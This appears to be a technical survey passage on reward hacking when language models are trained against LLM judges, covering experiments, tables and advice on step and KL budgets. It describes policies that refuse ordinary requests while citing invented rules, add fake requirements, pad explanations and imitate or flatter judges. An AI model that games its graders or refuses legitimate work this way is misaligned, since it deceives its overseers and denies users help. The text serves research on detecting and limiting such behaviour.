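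They also trained judges to reason before scoring, first by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then by using reinforcement learning to match its scores. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold reward rose until the end of training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold reward still peaked and then fell, but the peak was higher and the decline less severe than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

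Before training the policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold reward by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
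| 4 billion, reasoning, trained only to match scores | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8 billion, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

Agreement on the 738 answers was a poor predictor of how a judge's policy would fare in training. The judge with the highest agreement was among those whose policies declined, and two judges of the same size whose agreement differed by less than a point produced opposite curves. The answers came from other models, so agreement could not show how each judge would treat the unusual answers that a policy learns to write under optimization pressure.

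Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from the gold judge, and policies trained against these judges did worse on average. The judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens led to more severe reward hacking than the one that reasoned for about 200, and neither worked as well as the judge that reasoned for nearly 1,000.

### When a missing decline means a bad reference

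In this experiment, Llama-3.1-8B trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests and cite invented rules, and the gold judge scored it highly. The rising curves suggest that a good enough judge removes the turning point, but they may partly reflect this kind of exploitation.

Gold reward rose fairly slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Liu and colleagues think the policies had probably discovered an effective strategy by then. They inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy and found that all of them used the same strategy. Their example comes from step 1,100, so it does not show how much of the slow improvement before step 700 was genuine.

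The problem did not show up on a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On creative writing, the policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, but it scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts. It had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real, so it marked down the competing answer for ignoring them. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the size of the effect depends on the policy as well as the judge.

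Liu and colleagues conclude that judges learn more from the gold judge's reasoning than from its scores alone. Another possible explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning picks up its blind spots, so an answer that fools one also fools the other. A judge trained only on scores would have different blind spots, so the gold judge would notice the exploitation. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be partly right. GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges and was fooled too, so at least some of the weakness is common to several judges.

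A rising gold curve is good evidence for a longer budget only if the reference makes different errors from the grader. A developer can test this by reading a sample of answers, especially after a sudden acceleration, or by asking the judges a different kind of question, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when they removed the rubric.

### Which errors cause harm

The experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoid this problem with a reference that the policy can't influence. Each task involves a set of rules that allow or block an action by an AI agent, based on ten features such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determine each decision.

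The policy explains a decision by naming the features behind it. The true reward is mainly an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of named features that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant features that the policy names). If three features are relevant and the policy names exactly those three, it scores 1. If it names those three and five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.55.

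Before training, the researchers measured each damaged verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, which started with a true reward of 0.731, against each verifier for 150 steps. The final column gives the true reward on 96 new cases, with a second figure where they repeated the run with a different random seed.

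| What the verifier did | Selection error | True reward after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scored everything exactly | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Used rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confused similar features | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Relied on a language model to read the explanation | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Misread each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Misread each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
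| Misread each feature at random 30% of the time | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Rewarded recall but not precision | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Checked only that the named features were enough to fix the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checked only the decision, not the reasons | 0.50 | 0.714 |

(The selection error for the language model comes from the training rules, and the others from a separate set of test explanations.)

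The policy exploited the verifier most clearly when the verifier checked only that the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming more features can never lower this score, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. The average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. At the end of the first run, the proxy reward on the new cases was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Rewarding recall without precision had a similar effect, with a final proxy reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

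The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Nearly all the policy's answers already had the right decision, so every answer in a group received the same score and GRPO had nothing to reinforce. In 137 of 150 steps, the policy did not change. A longer budget would not help here and may do harm. In one later run with the same verifier, true reward ended 0.094 below the result with the exact verifier, about the same gap as with the padding.

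Random misreading produced no exploitation, but at high rates it still harmed the policy. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations, which is much more noise than wrong verdicts on 15% of answers. That may be why the policy got worse here, while random verifier noise of up to 20% did little damage in *Wrong the Same Way*. The proxy reward ended below the true reward, so the verifier underrated the policy.

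The harmless verifiers were often wrong about the score but usually right about which answer was better. In one run with a missing rule, the average proxy reward ended at 0.458, while the true reward was 0.840. Under GRPO, a grader that scores every answer 0.3 too low also lowers the group's average by 0.3, so the error doesn't affect training. An accuracy figure that counts all wrong scores equally can therefore make a usable grader look bad.

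The language model that read the explanations was Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. At the start, it gave the policy 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. Its low selection error suggested that the policy would not, and the final reward of 0.865 was level with that from training on the exact verifier. This was only one run, but it suggests that a judge can overestimate reward on average without being easy to exploit.

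### How far a test before training can predict the harm

The researchers also tried to predict the size of the harm. They defined it as the gap between the final true reward after exact training and after training against the damaged verifier, and fitted

harm ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the policy received a usable signal. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score answers too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the formula predicts a loss of 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. The likely reason for the difference is that an optimistic verifier gives the policy something to aim for, such as padding, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes signal by undervaluing good answers.

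When the experiment was repeated with different software, optimistic verifiers again did more harm, but the size of the effect changed. The new values of β were 0.57 and 0.18. The padding verifier caused a loss of 0.218 in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten new runs. The researchers tested whether the size of the trained adapter, numerical precision or extra training explained the difference, but none did.

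The same verifier could also be harmless or harmful depending on the starting policy. When Phi-3.5-mini started with a true reward of 0.672, the loss was only 0.017. When more supervised training had raised its starting reward to 0.764, the loss was 0.087.

This limits how much a developer can learn about the budget from the formula. All the main runs lasted 150 steps, and the intermediate checks used only eight cases each, so the experiments measure the harm at one budget and do not locate a peak. They do support predicting the kind of failure to expect and roughly ranking verifiers by risk.

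The penalty for padding also depended on the task. The researchers tested the trained policies on real access rules, where naming nearly every feature carries little penalty. The policy that had learned to pad had among the lowest precision, but its F1 was 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the policies trained on the exact verifier. The F1 differences were within the margin of error. An overall score can therefore hide exploitation even when a program computes that score exactly.

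### Equally accurate labels, different students

For imitation, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that a grader's accuracy does not determine how good its student will be. They consider students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and they measure squared error. In the simplest case, the student can represent some patterns perfectly and others not at all. The grader's error then splits into a part I that the student inherits and a part F that it filters out because it can't represent it. If A is the error that the student would have even with true labels, then

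grader's error = I + F

student's error = A + I

The student beats its grader exactly when F, the grader error it filters out, is larger than A, the error it adds. The grader's accuracy reflects both F and I, the error the student inherits, but only I carries over to the student. In one of their examples, the grader's average error is 5 in two situations, while the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if A is 2 and the grader's error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. The student's error is 3 if it filters out the larger part and inherits the smaller, and 6, worse than its grader's, if it does the reverse.

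Unlabeled data can't show which situation applies, so a developer needs some true labels. Li and Cai give an example in which the same graders produce the same labels and the same students under two different truths. Under one truth, a student's error is 1 larger than its grader's, and under the other it is 3 smaller. The number of true labels needed to choose among several graders depends on how many graders there are and on how their students differ, but it does not grow with the size of the student's representation. With four graders, a developer has at most three unknown quantities to estimate.

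The theorems cover gradient descent that starts from zero and stops at a time fixed in advance, but not the nonlinear fine-tuning of a language model. They show that accuracy can mislead and explain why, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, labels with the same error rate led to different accuracy curves, which is direct evidence that the problem also arises with language models.

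The imitation example from the previous section shows how this affects the budget. The student in that example learned the true signal at speed 1 and the grader's error more slowly. The table varies the size of the error and how fast the student learns it.

| Grader's squared error | Speed of learning the error | Best stopping time | Student's squared error at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.007 |
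| 0.125 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.115 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.057 |

Halving the grader's error without changing its kind moves the best stopping time only from 3.2 to 3.5, while making the error easier to learn changes it much more. The grader in the last row is more accurate than the one in the first row, but its student has to stop earlier and still ends up with eight times the error of the first grader's student.

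### Setting the budget before training

A developer can start by checking a sample of the answers or rubric items that the grader passed and counting how many should have failed. Estimates put the share of wrong passes at 37% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. Checking a hundred passes from each would usually be enough to tell two such graders apart, because each figure would have a standard error of four or five percentage points. The developer can then estimate how much exploitation to expect at the start of training, but not whether it will grow.

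To judge how much an error will grow during training, the developer has to look at what kind of error it is. The test in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives the grader pairs of explanations, some deliberately padded, incomplete or wrong, and checks whether it prefers the better one. A developer can add examples of anything the policy could easily do more of, such as writing longer answers, refusing, or praising its own work. If the grader prefers these to honest answers, a small budget is sensible even if the grader's overall accuracy is high. The method works only for exploits that somebody anticipates, and few people would have anticipated the invented platform rules.

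If a new grader makes the same kinds of errors as the old one but fewer of them, the old budget is a reasonable minimum. The peak will probably be later and higher, but it is hard to say how much later. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, halving the disagreement with the panel moved the peak from step 200 to step 350. In the reinforcement learning example from the previous section, halving the initial share of wrong accepted answers moved it only from step 63 to step 74. These results don't justify doubling the budget because a grader makes half as many mistakes.

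If the errors are of a different kind, the old budget is not a useful guide. Mostly random errors slow learning, so the developer needs to train for more steps or grade each answer several times. Repeated grading averages out the random errors but not the systematic ones. If the grader gives almost every answer the same score, the policy will learn little from more steps, and the developer needs a finer score before setting any budget.

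## Adjusting the budget to the strength of the policy

Developers often replace the policy but keep the grader. If the new policy is a larger model, they may also want to keep the step limit that worked for the old one. Whether that limit still works depends on what determines when exploitation starts, and there are two competing accounts.

According to the gap account, the training budget depends on the policy–grader gap, the difference in capability between the policy and its grader. A stronger policy finds the grader's errors sooner, so the budget has to shrink whenever the policy improves and the grader doesn't. According to the grader account, the grader's own errors determine how soon and how far a policy can exploit it, and the choice of policy matters little, so the same budget would still work for a stronger policy.

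Changing only the grader can't settle the question, because making the grader worse also changes the gap, so both accounts predict that it becomes easier to exploit. Their predictions differ when different policies train against the same grader, and when different graders are ahead of their policies by a similar amount.

### Larger policies against the same grader

In 2022, Gao and colleagues optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. They thought the larger policy might overoptimize much sooner, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The difference between proxy and gold reward, which they treat as a sign of how much the policy exploits the grader, was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak.

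The results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters. The policies were 100 and 500 times the size of the small reward model, but the first was less than half the size of the large one and the second was twice its size. The two policies therefore peaked at about the same point whether both were far larger than the grader or only one was larger.

The test could still have missed a small effect. In the main experiments, the proxy reward models varied in size by a factor of a thousand, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of size. The fivefold change in policy size covers less than a quarter of that range on a logarithmic scale, so if policy size mattered as much as reward-model size, the shift would have been modest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes may not reveal a trend. They also mention internal findings that contradict one of their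 results, but that result concerns how much preference data larger reward models need, not policy size.

Their tentative explanation is that a larger policy only provides a better starting point. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal result is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

where π₀ is the initial policy and r(y) is the proxy reward of answer y. The exponential factor depends on the grader and the penalty, and the policy's size affects only π₀. If the proxy scores of the initial policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, raising the average score by δ in this way costs

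KL = δ² / (2σ²)

Two policies whose scores vary equally would need the same number of nats for the same increase in average proxy score, whatever their sizes. A policy with more uniform answers would gain less from the same KL. With σ = 1, 8 nats raise the average proxy score by 4 points, and with σ = 0.8 they raise it by 3.2. This could be why the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less, but Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and actual reinforcement learning uses much more KL than the ideal solution.

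Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with larger policies, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, again using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For all three, the reference panel rejected about 39% of newly credited rubric items at the first checkpoint, and this exploitation rate rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. Step 400 was the last checkpoint of the largest policy's run, so its true peak may have been later. If stronger policies stopped benefiting from the grader sooner, the largest policy should have peaked first, but it peaked last. Small differences between these peaks mean little, because there was only one run per size and the 7-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 200 when measured on HealthBench instead.

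All three policies reached similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel. The grader therefore overrated the larger policies less at the end of training, even though their exploitation rate, the share of new credits that were undeserved, grew just as much. This rate covers only what a policy gained since the previous checkpoint.

The policies' range of capability may also have been too narrow to test the gap account. GPT-4o-mini was probably more capable than the smallest policy and may not have been clearly weaker than the largest.

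### When the policy makes a difference

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. They found that more capable agents could exploit a flawed reward more, and that in some environments the change was sudden. Similar peaks for two or three policies therefore can't rule out a jump in exploitation at some higher level of capability. Gao and colleagues considered their own policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their scaling laws may break down for policies that can.

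In direct preference training, smaller policies were more prone to overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with the same KL penalty settings. The smallest model moved much further from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost at once. The largest was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimization.

The researchers also measured how much of each model's learned preference was simply a preference for length. They compared the probability of an answer y after training with its probability under the reference model, and fitted

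log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = γ · length(y) + error

The better length alone predicts the left side, the more the model has learned to favor or avoid answers because of their length. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and at every model size it explained more when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or with little room to change, relies more on simple features.

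A small budget may not always be safe, because a policy may learn the simplest shortcut first. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, penalizing length changed how the win rate varied with KL, but the win rate still fell at high KL.

These runs don't show that large policies are safer with any grader. In DPO, the logarithm on the left side of the formula, multiplied by the strength of the KL penalty, acts as the model's own reward function, so a larger policy also has a larger built-in reward model. The result may be another case of what Gao and colleagues found, that larger separate reward models withstood more optimization.

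Differences between policies other than size can also matter. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, extra supervised training made Phi-3.5-mini more vulnerable to the same flawed verifier. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Llama policies fooled an outside judge more than Qwen policies did.

### A judge weaker than its policy

Most judges in recent experiments are at least as capable as the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker judge to model a future in which a lab uses its previous generation of models to train the next. Their policy was in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The task was competition mathematics, where a program could check the answers for evaluation.

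The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. For each solution, the judge gave eight independent verdicts, and the reward was the share that accepted the answer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. A policy trained with the true answers reached 77.3%.

An LLM judge can also attempt the task, so performance gap recovered (PGR) applies to this reinforcement learning setup too. At its peak, the policy recovered (72.6 − 66.7) / (77.3 − 66.7) = 0.56 of the gap. A policy can therefore improve a good deal by training against a grader weaker than itself before its performance declines.

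The policy learned to write remarks imitating the judge, use authoritative language, and declare problems flawed. About 90% of its solutions contained such imitations 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's visible reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as a problem that gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, which is the gap account. But they used only one starting policy, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge. When they weakened the judge further by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. The grader account also implies this result, because the judge itself had become worse.

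In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues prompted the policy to give wrong answers, which greatly reduced its initial accuracy. Training against the weakened judge, it spent about the first 20% of the run learning to ignore the instruction. It then began to exploit the judge, but more slowly than the policy with the ordinary prompt. They think this was because its reward was already high, leaving less to gain. The same model with the same judge can therefore reach its turning point at different steps, depending on how much it has to learn first.

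In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that they suspect strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. A single policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup the team tried. If they are right, a better grader alone would delay the decline but not prevent it.

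Kenton and colleagues' remedy is to use the policy's own ability to help the judge. In debate training, the policy writes a solution, then plays a critic who argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both. If the judge gives the solution a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, or 0.76 of the gap by the same calculation, and then stayed roughly level. They report a recovery of 45%, measured from the peak of the policy trained without a critic instead of from the judge's own accuracy.

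A critic that improves with the policy could keep a fixed grader useful for longer. In preliminary experiments, using a critic that did not train with the policy gave similar or worse results than using no critic. With a weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the ordinary judge.

The comparison in steps is not entirely fair, because debate used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on solutions. This made the policy change more slowly, which probably explains some of the delay in exploitation. The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When its replies had no word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made it harder for the critic to explain subtle mistakes.

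### Separating the gap from the judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested the two accounts against each other. He is not the Wang of Wang, Hao and colleagues, who planted biases in a judge. Wang (2026) designed the study and directed Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to run the computations and write the manuscript.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After some supervised training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was correct. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four GRPO runs each.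 The runs lasted 150 to 250 steps and used no KL penalty.

For each combination, Wang fixed a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. He then tracked the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers above the threshold, and converted it into a fooled fraction:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the false positive rate before training. If the judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, h is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The onset of exploitation is the first step at which h reaches 0.3 or 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

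The capability gap in this study is the judge's lead over the policy:

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and AUC, as before, measures how reliably correct answers rank above wrong ones. A larger gap means a judge further ahead, so if the gap account is right, exploitation should start later. The table compares the two policies under the four judges that Wang used with both.

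| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC before training | Judge's lead | Step at which h reached 0.3 | Plateau of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 45 | 0.41 |
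| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34 | 0.80 |

Each judge had a much smaller lead over the larger policy than over the smaller one, so by the gap account the larger policy should have fooled it sooner. Instead, the larger policy took longer to fool three of the four judges, though only slightly longer for the smallest, and about as long to fool the fourth. Changing the judge had a bigger effect. For the smaller policy, replacing the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 7-billion one delayed the onset of exploitation from step 17 to step 49.

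Before running the decisive comparisons, Wang chose two pairs of combinations for which the accounts make different predictions. In one pair, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the 3-billion Qwen judge, with a judge lead of 2.40, and the 1.5-billion policy trained against the 7-billion judge, with a judge lead of 1.49. By the gap account, the first policy should have fooled its judge no sooner than the second. It reached h = 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, at roughly step 26 instead of step 90, and its plateau was 0.40 higher. In the other pair, the combination with the larger lead reached h = 0.5 about 1.9 times sooner.

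The factor of 3.5 depends partly on the threshold, because the 7-billion-parameter judge's plateau was below 0.5 and one of the four runs never reached that level. At h = 0.3, the factor was 2.6. The direction was the same at both thresholds, whether measured in KL or in steps, and also at the plateau. This is fairly strong evidence against the gap account for models of this size.

The evidence for the grader account is less complete. Across the 12 combinations, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Judges with higher AUC tended to be exploited less, but the two correlations are too uncertain to show that AUC predicts the plateau better than the gap does. Neither measure's correlation with the onset was clearly different from zero. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the combinations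 share judges and policies.

AUC also did not capture everything about a judge. With judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy plateaued at 0.37 with Qwen, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo. Wang also tried to predict the plateaus of three new judges before training. A formula based on AUC missed by 0.095 on average, and a more elaborate measure chosen from earlier runs missed by 0.188. Three judges are too few to establish which is the better predictor.

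### Exploitation without a gain to lose

Accuracy under the judges never clearly rose, so Wang's onset is not a turning point. When the policies answered held-out problems with their most likely solution, no combination improved by more than 0.04 on average, about the sampling error with 200 problems. Accuracy fell sharply under weaker judges, and the smaller policy dropped from 33% to 2% against the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

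Accuracy on answers sampled during training rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the four that Wang checked, this was mostly because the policies gave their most likely answer more often. That answer was correct about as often as before. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy had risen by 0.23, but the accuracy of its most likely answer had risen by only 0.035, which was within the margin of error. A developer who watches only sampled accuracy could mistake this greater consistency for learning.

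Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward to test whether the recipe could improve the policies. The larger policy improved by 0.054 (interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress under them. The smaller policy improved by only 0.022, which was not clearly different from zero, so the judges may not be the reason its accuracy stayed flat under them. The study can be used to compare how quickly policies fool a judge, but not to find the best budget.

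The study also barely covers judges weaker than the policy. Wang first tried a 0.5-billion Qwen judge for the 1.5-billion policy, but its AUC of 0.581 was below the minimum he had set. The Qwen3-0.6B judge he used instead solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, nearly as many as the policy. The policy fooled it no sooner than it fooled the 1.5-billion Qwen2.5 judge, and the plateaus were about the same, with h at 0.97 or above. This single combination is weak evidence in either direction, because h had almost no room to rise further and the two judges came from different model families. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Wang notes that he can't exclude a sudden shift like the one Pan and colleagues found.

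Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested larger models in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2025), which ICLR 2026 rejected. According to Wang's summary, they used an online form of DPO on creative writing, with policies and reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The size of the reward model mattered most, even when it was already far larger than the policy. That agrees with the grader account, but a rejected paper on a subjective task should carry less weight than the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

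### Steps, nats or proxy reward

Whether a stronger policy needs a different budget also depends on whether the budget is measured in KL or in steps. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the larger and smaller policies peaked at the same KL, but the 6-billion-parameter policy's KL grew more slowly, so it must have peaked at a later step. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in these runs. If a larger policy has half the KL of a smaller one at every step, it needs √2 ≈ 1.4 times as many steps to reach the same KL. A developer who kept the smaller policy's step limit would stop training the larger one too early.

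Wang's results also depended on the threshold h and on whether training was measured in steps or KL. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy reached h = 0.5 in about half as many steps as the smaller one, which would support the gap account. It reached h = 0.3 about 10% sooner in steps but about 9% later in KL, and neither difference was statistically clear. Three of the four runs with the smaller policy never reached h = 0.5, so the comparison at that threshold relies heavily on how the statistical model handles such runs.

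KL is not a universal unit for policies either. In the earlier growth example, doubling the policy's initial accuracy changed the KL at the peak much more than it changed the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found the opposite with real models, perhaps because a fivefold difference in model size matters less than a doubling of initial accuracy.

A target for the proxy reward is the hardest to carry over to a policy of different strength. The three policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained reached similar proxy rewards but different reference rewards, so similar scores from GPT-4o-mini corresponded to different real quality. A stronger policy also tends to start with a higher proxy reward, so it gets less training if the team stops at a fixed score. If the team instead stops after a fixed increase, the stronger policy may reach the grader's maximum score first.

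### Training a stronger policy with the same grader

The old KL budget is the best first estimate for a moderately larger policy from the same family, provided the training method stays the same. The old step limit is less reliable, because a larger policy may move a different distance in each step. A first run should record KL at every checkpoint so that the team can compare the two policies. If the curves from Gao and colleagues apply, misjudging the KL at the peak by a factor of two loses less than a tenth of the gain, so there's little reason to adjust precisely for policy size.

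The team should expect a smaller improvement than it got from the weaker policy. That improvement may be too small to be worth the risk of exploitation, even though the turning point hasn't moved.

The grader needs a new accuracy test on the stronger policy's own answers. In Wang's experiments, all four judges that scored both policies were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the larger policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge initially accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 36% of the larger policy's. But the larger policy gave fewer wrong answers, so at the policies' accuracy in the first ten training steps, only about 30% of the answers the judge accepted from it were wrong, compared with about half for the smaller policy. A developer should measure both the share of wrong answers the grader accepts and the share of accepted answers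 that are wrong, because one can rise while the other falls.

The old budget is much less reliable once the policy is stronger than its grader. Kenton and colleagues studied only one such policy, and the decline in Burns and colleagues' weak-label experiments grew as the gap widened. The cautious approach is to save checkpoints more often, starting well below the old budget, and to read answers at each one for tricks the previous policy never used.

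A team that wants more improvement from a stronger policy will probably gain more by improving the grader than by adjusting the budget, though the gain depends on the new grader. In Wang's experiments, replacing the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 7-billion one nearly tripled the number of steps before exploitation began for the smaller policy and doubled it for the larger one, but replacing the 1.5-billion judge with the 3-billion one added only a few steps. Where no better judge exists, training the policy to criticize its own solutions is the most promising alternative, but Kenton and colleagues have tested it only on mathematics and with limits on what the critic could write.

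## Setting a KL limit or a KL penalty

The same number of steps can move two policies by very different amounts, so some developers restrict the distance directly. Under a hard limit, training can raise the policy's proxy reward freely as long as its KL divergence from the initial policy stays below a fixed value K. With a KL penalty, the training objective is the average proxy reward minus λ·KL, so each additional nat of KL lowers the objective by λ.

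### The best policy under a limit or a penalty

As before, π₀ is the initial policy, r(y) is the proxy reward of answer y, and the ideal policy π* is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). It is ideal because, for any policy π, the penalized objective equals

λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/λ) under the initial policy. Only the second term depends on π, and it is never above zero, so the best possible policy is π* itself. A hard limit leads to the same family of solutions. For each K there is a λ at which π* lies exactly K nats from the start, and a looser limit corresponds to a smaller λ.

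In an invented example, the initial policy gives good answers 30% of the time, poor answers 69% of the time, and answers that exploit the grader 1% of the time. The grader scores them 0.7, 0.3 and 1.0. The table shows the ideal policy for several values of λ.

| λ | Good answers | Exploits | Poor answers | Average proxy reward | KL from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 30% | 1% | 69% | 0.43 | 0 |
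| 1 | 39% | 2% | 60% | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 10% | 21% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.15 | 71% | 18% | 11% | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 39% | 2% | 0.81 | 1.74 |
| 0.05 | 7% | 93% | 0% | 0.98 | 4.12 |

The share of good answers still peaks, at about λ = 0.15, so the penalty only replaces the choice of how many steps to allow with the choice of λ. Doubling λ from 0.15 lowers the share by 12 percentage points, while halving it lowers the share by 36, so it is safer to start with a strong penalty and weaken it.

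The peak exists because exploits score higher than good answers. If the grader only passes or fails answers, exploits and correct answers get the same reward, and the ideal policy keeps them in their original ratio on every prompt for any λ. In theory, accuracy then never declines as the penalty weakens.

Actual training does not follow the ideal solution. *Wrong the Same Way* trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, wrong answers received, on average, 12.8% of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, this share fell to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64 problems, the share rose by about 60 percentage points at one learning rate and changed little at a lower one. A penalty that kept training close to the ideal solution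 would have prevented the rise, but also the fall.

### Choosing λ or a target KL

The coefficient λ is a price in units of reward per nat, so a value that works for one grader means nothing for a grader with a different scale. Multiplying every score by ten requires a λ ten times as large. If the initial policy's proxy scores are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the ideal solution reaches K nats at

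λ = σ / √(2K)

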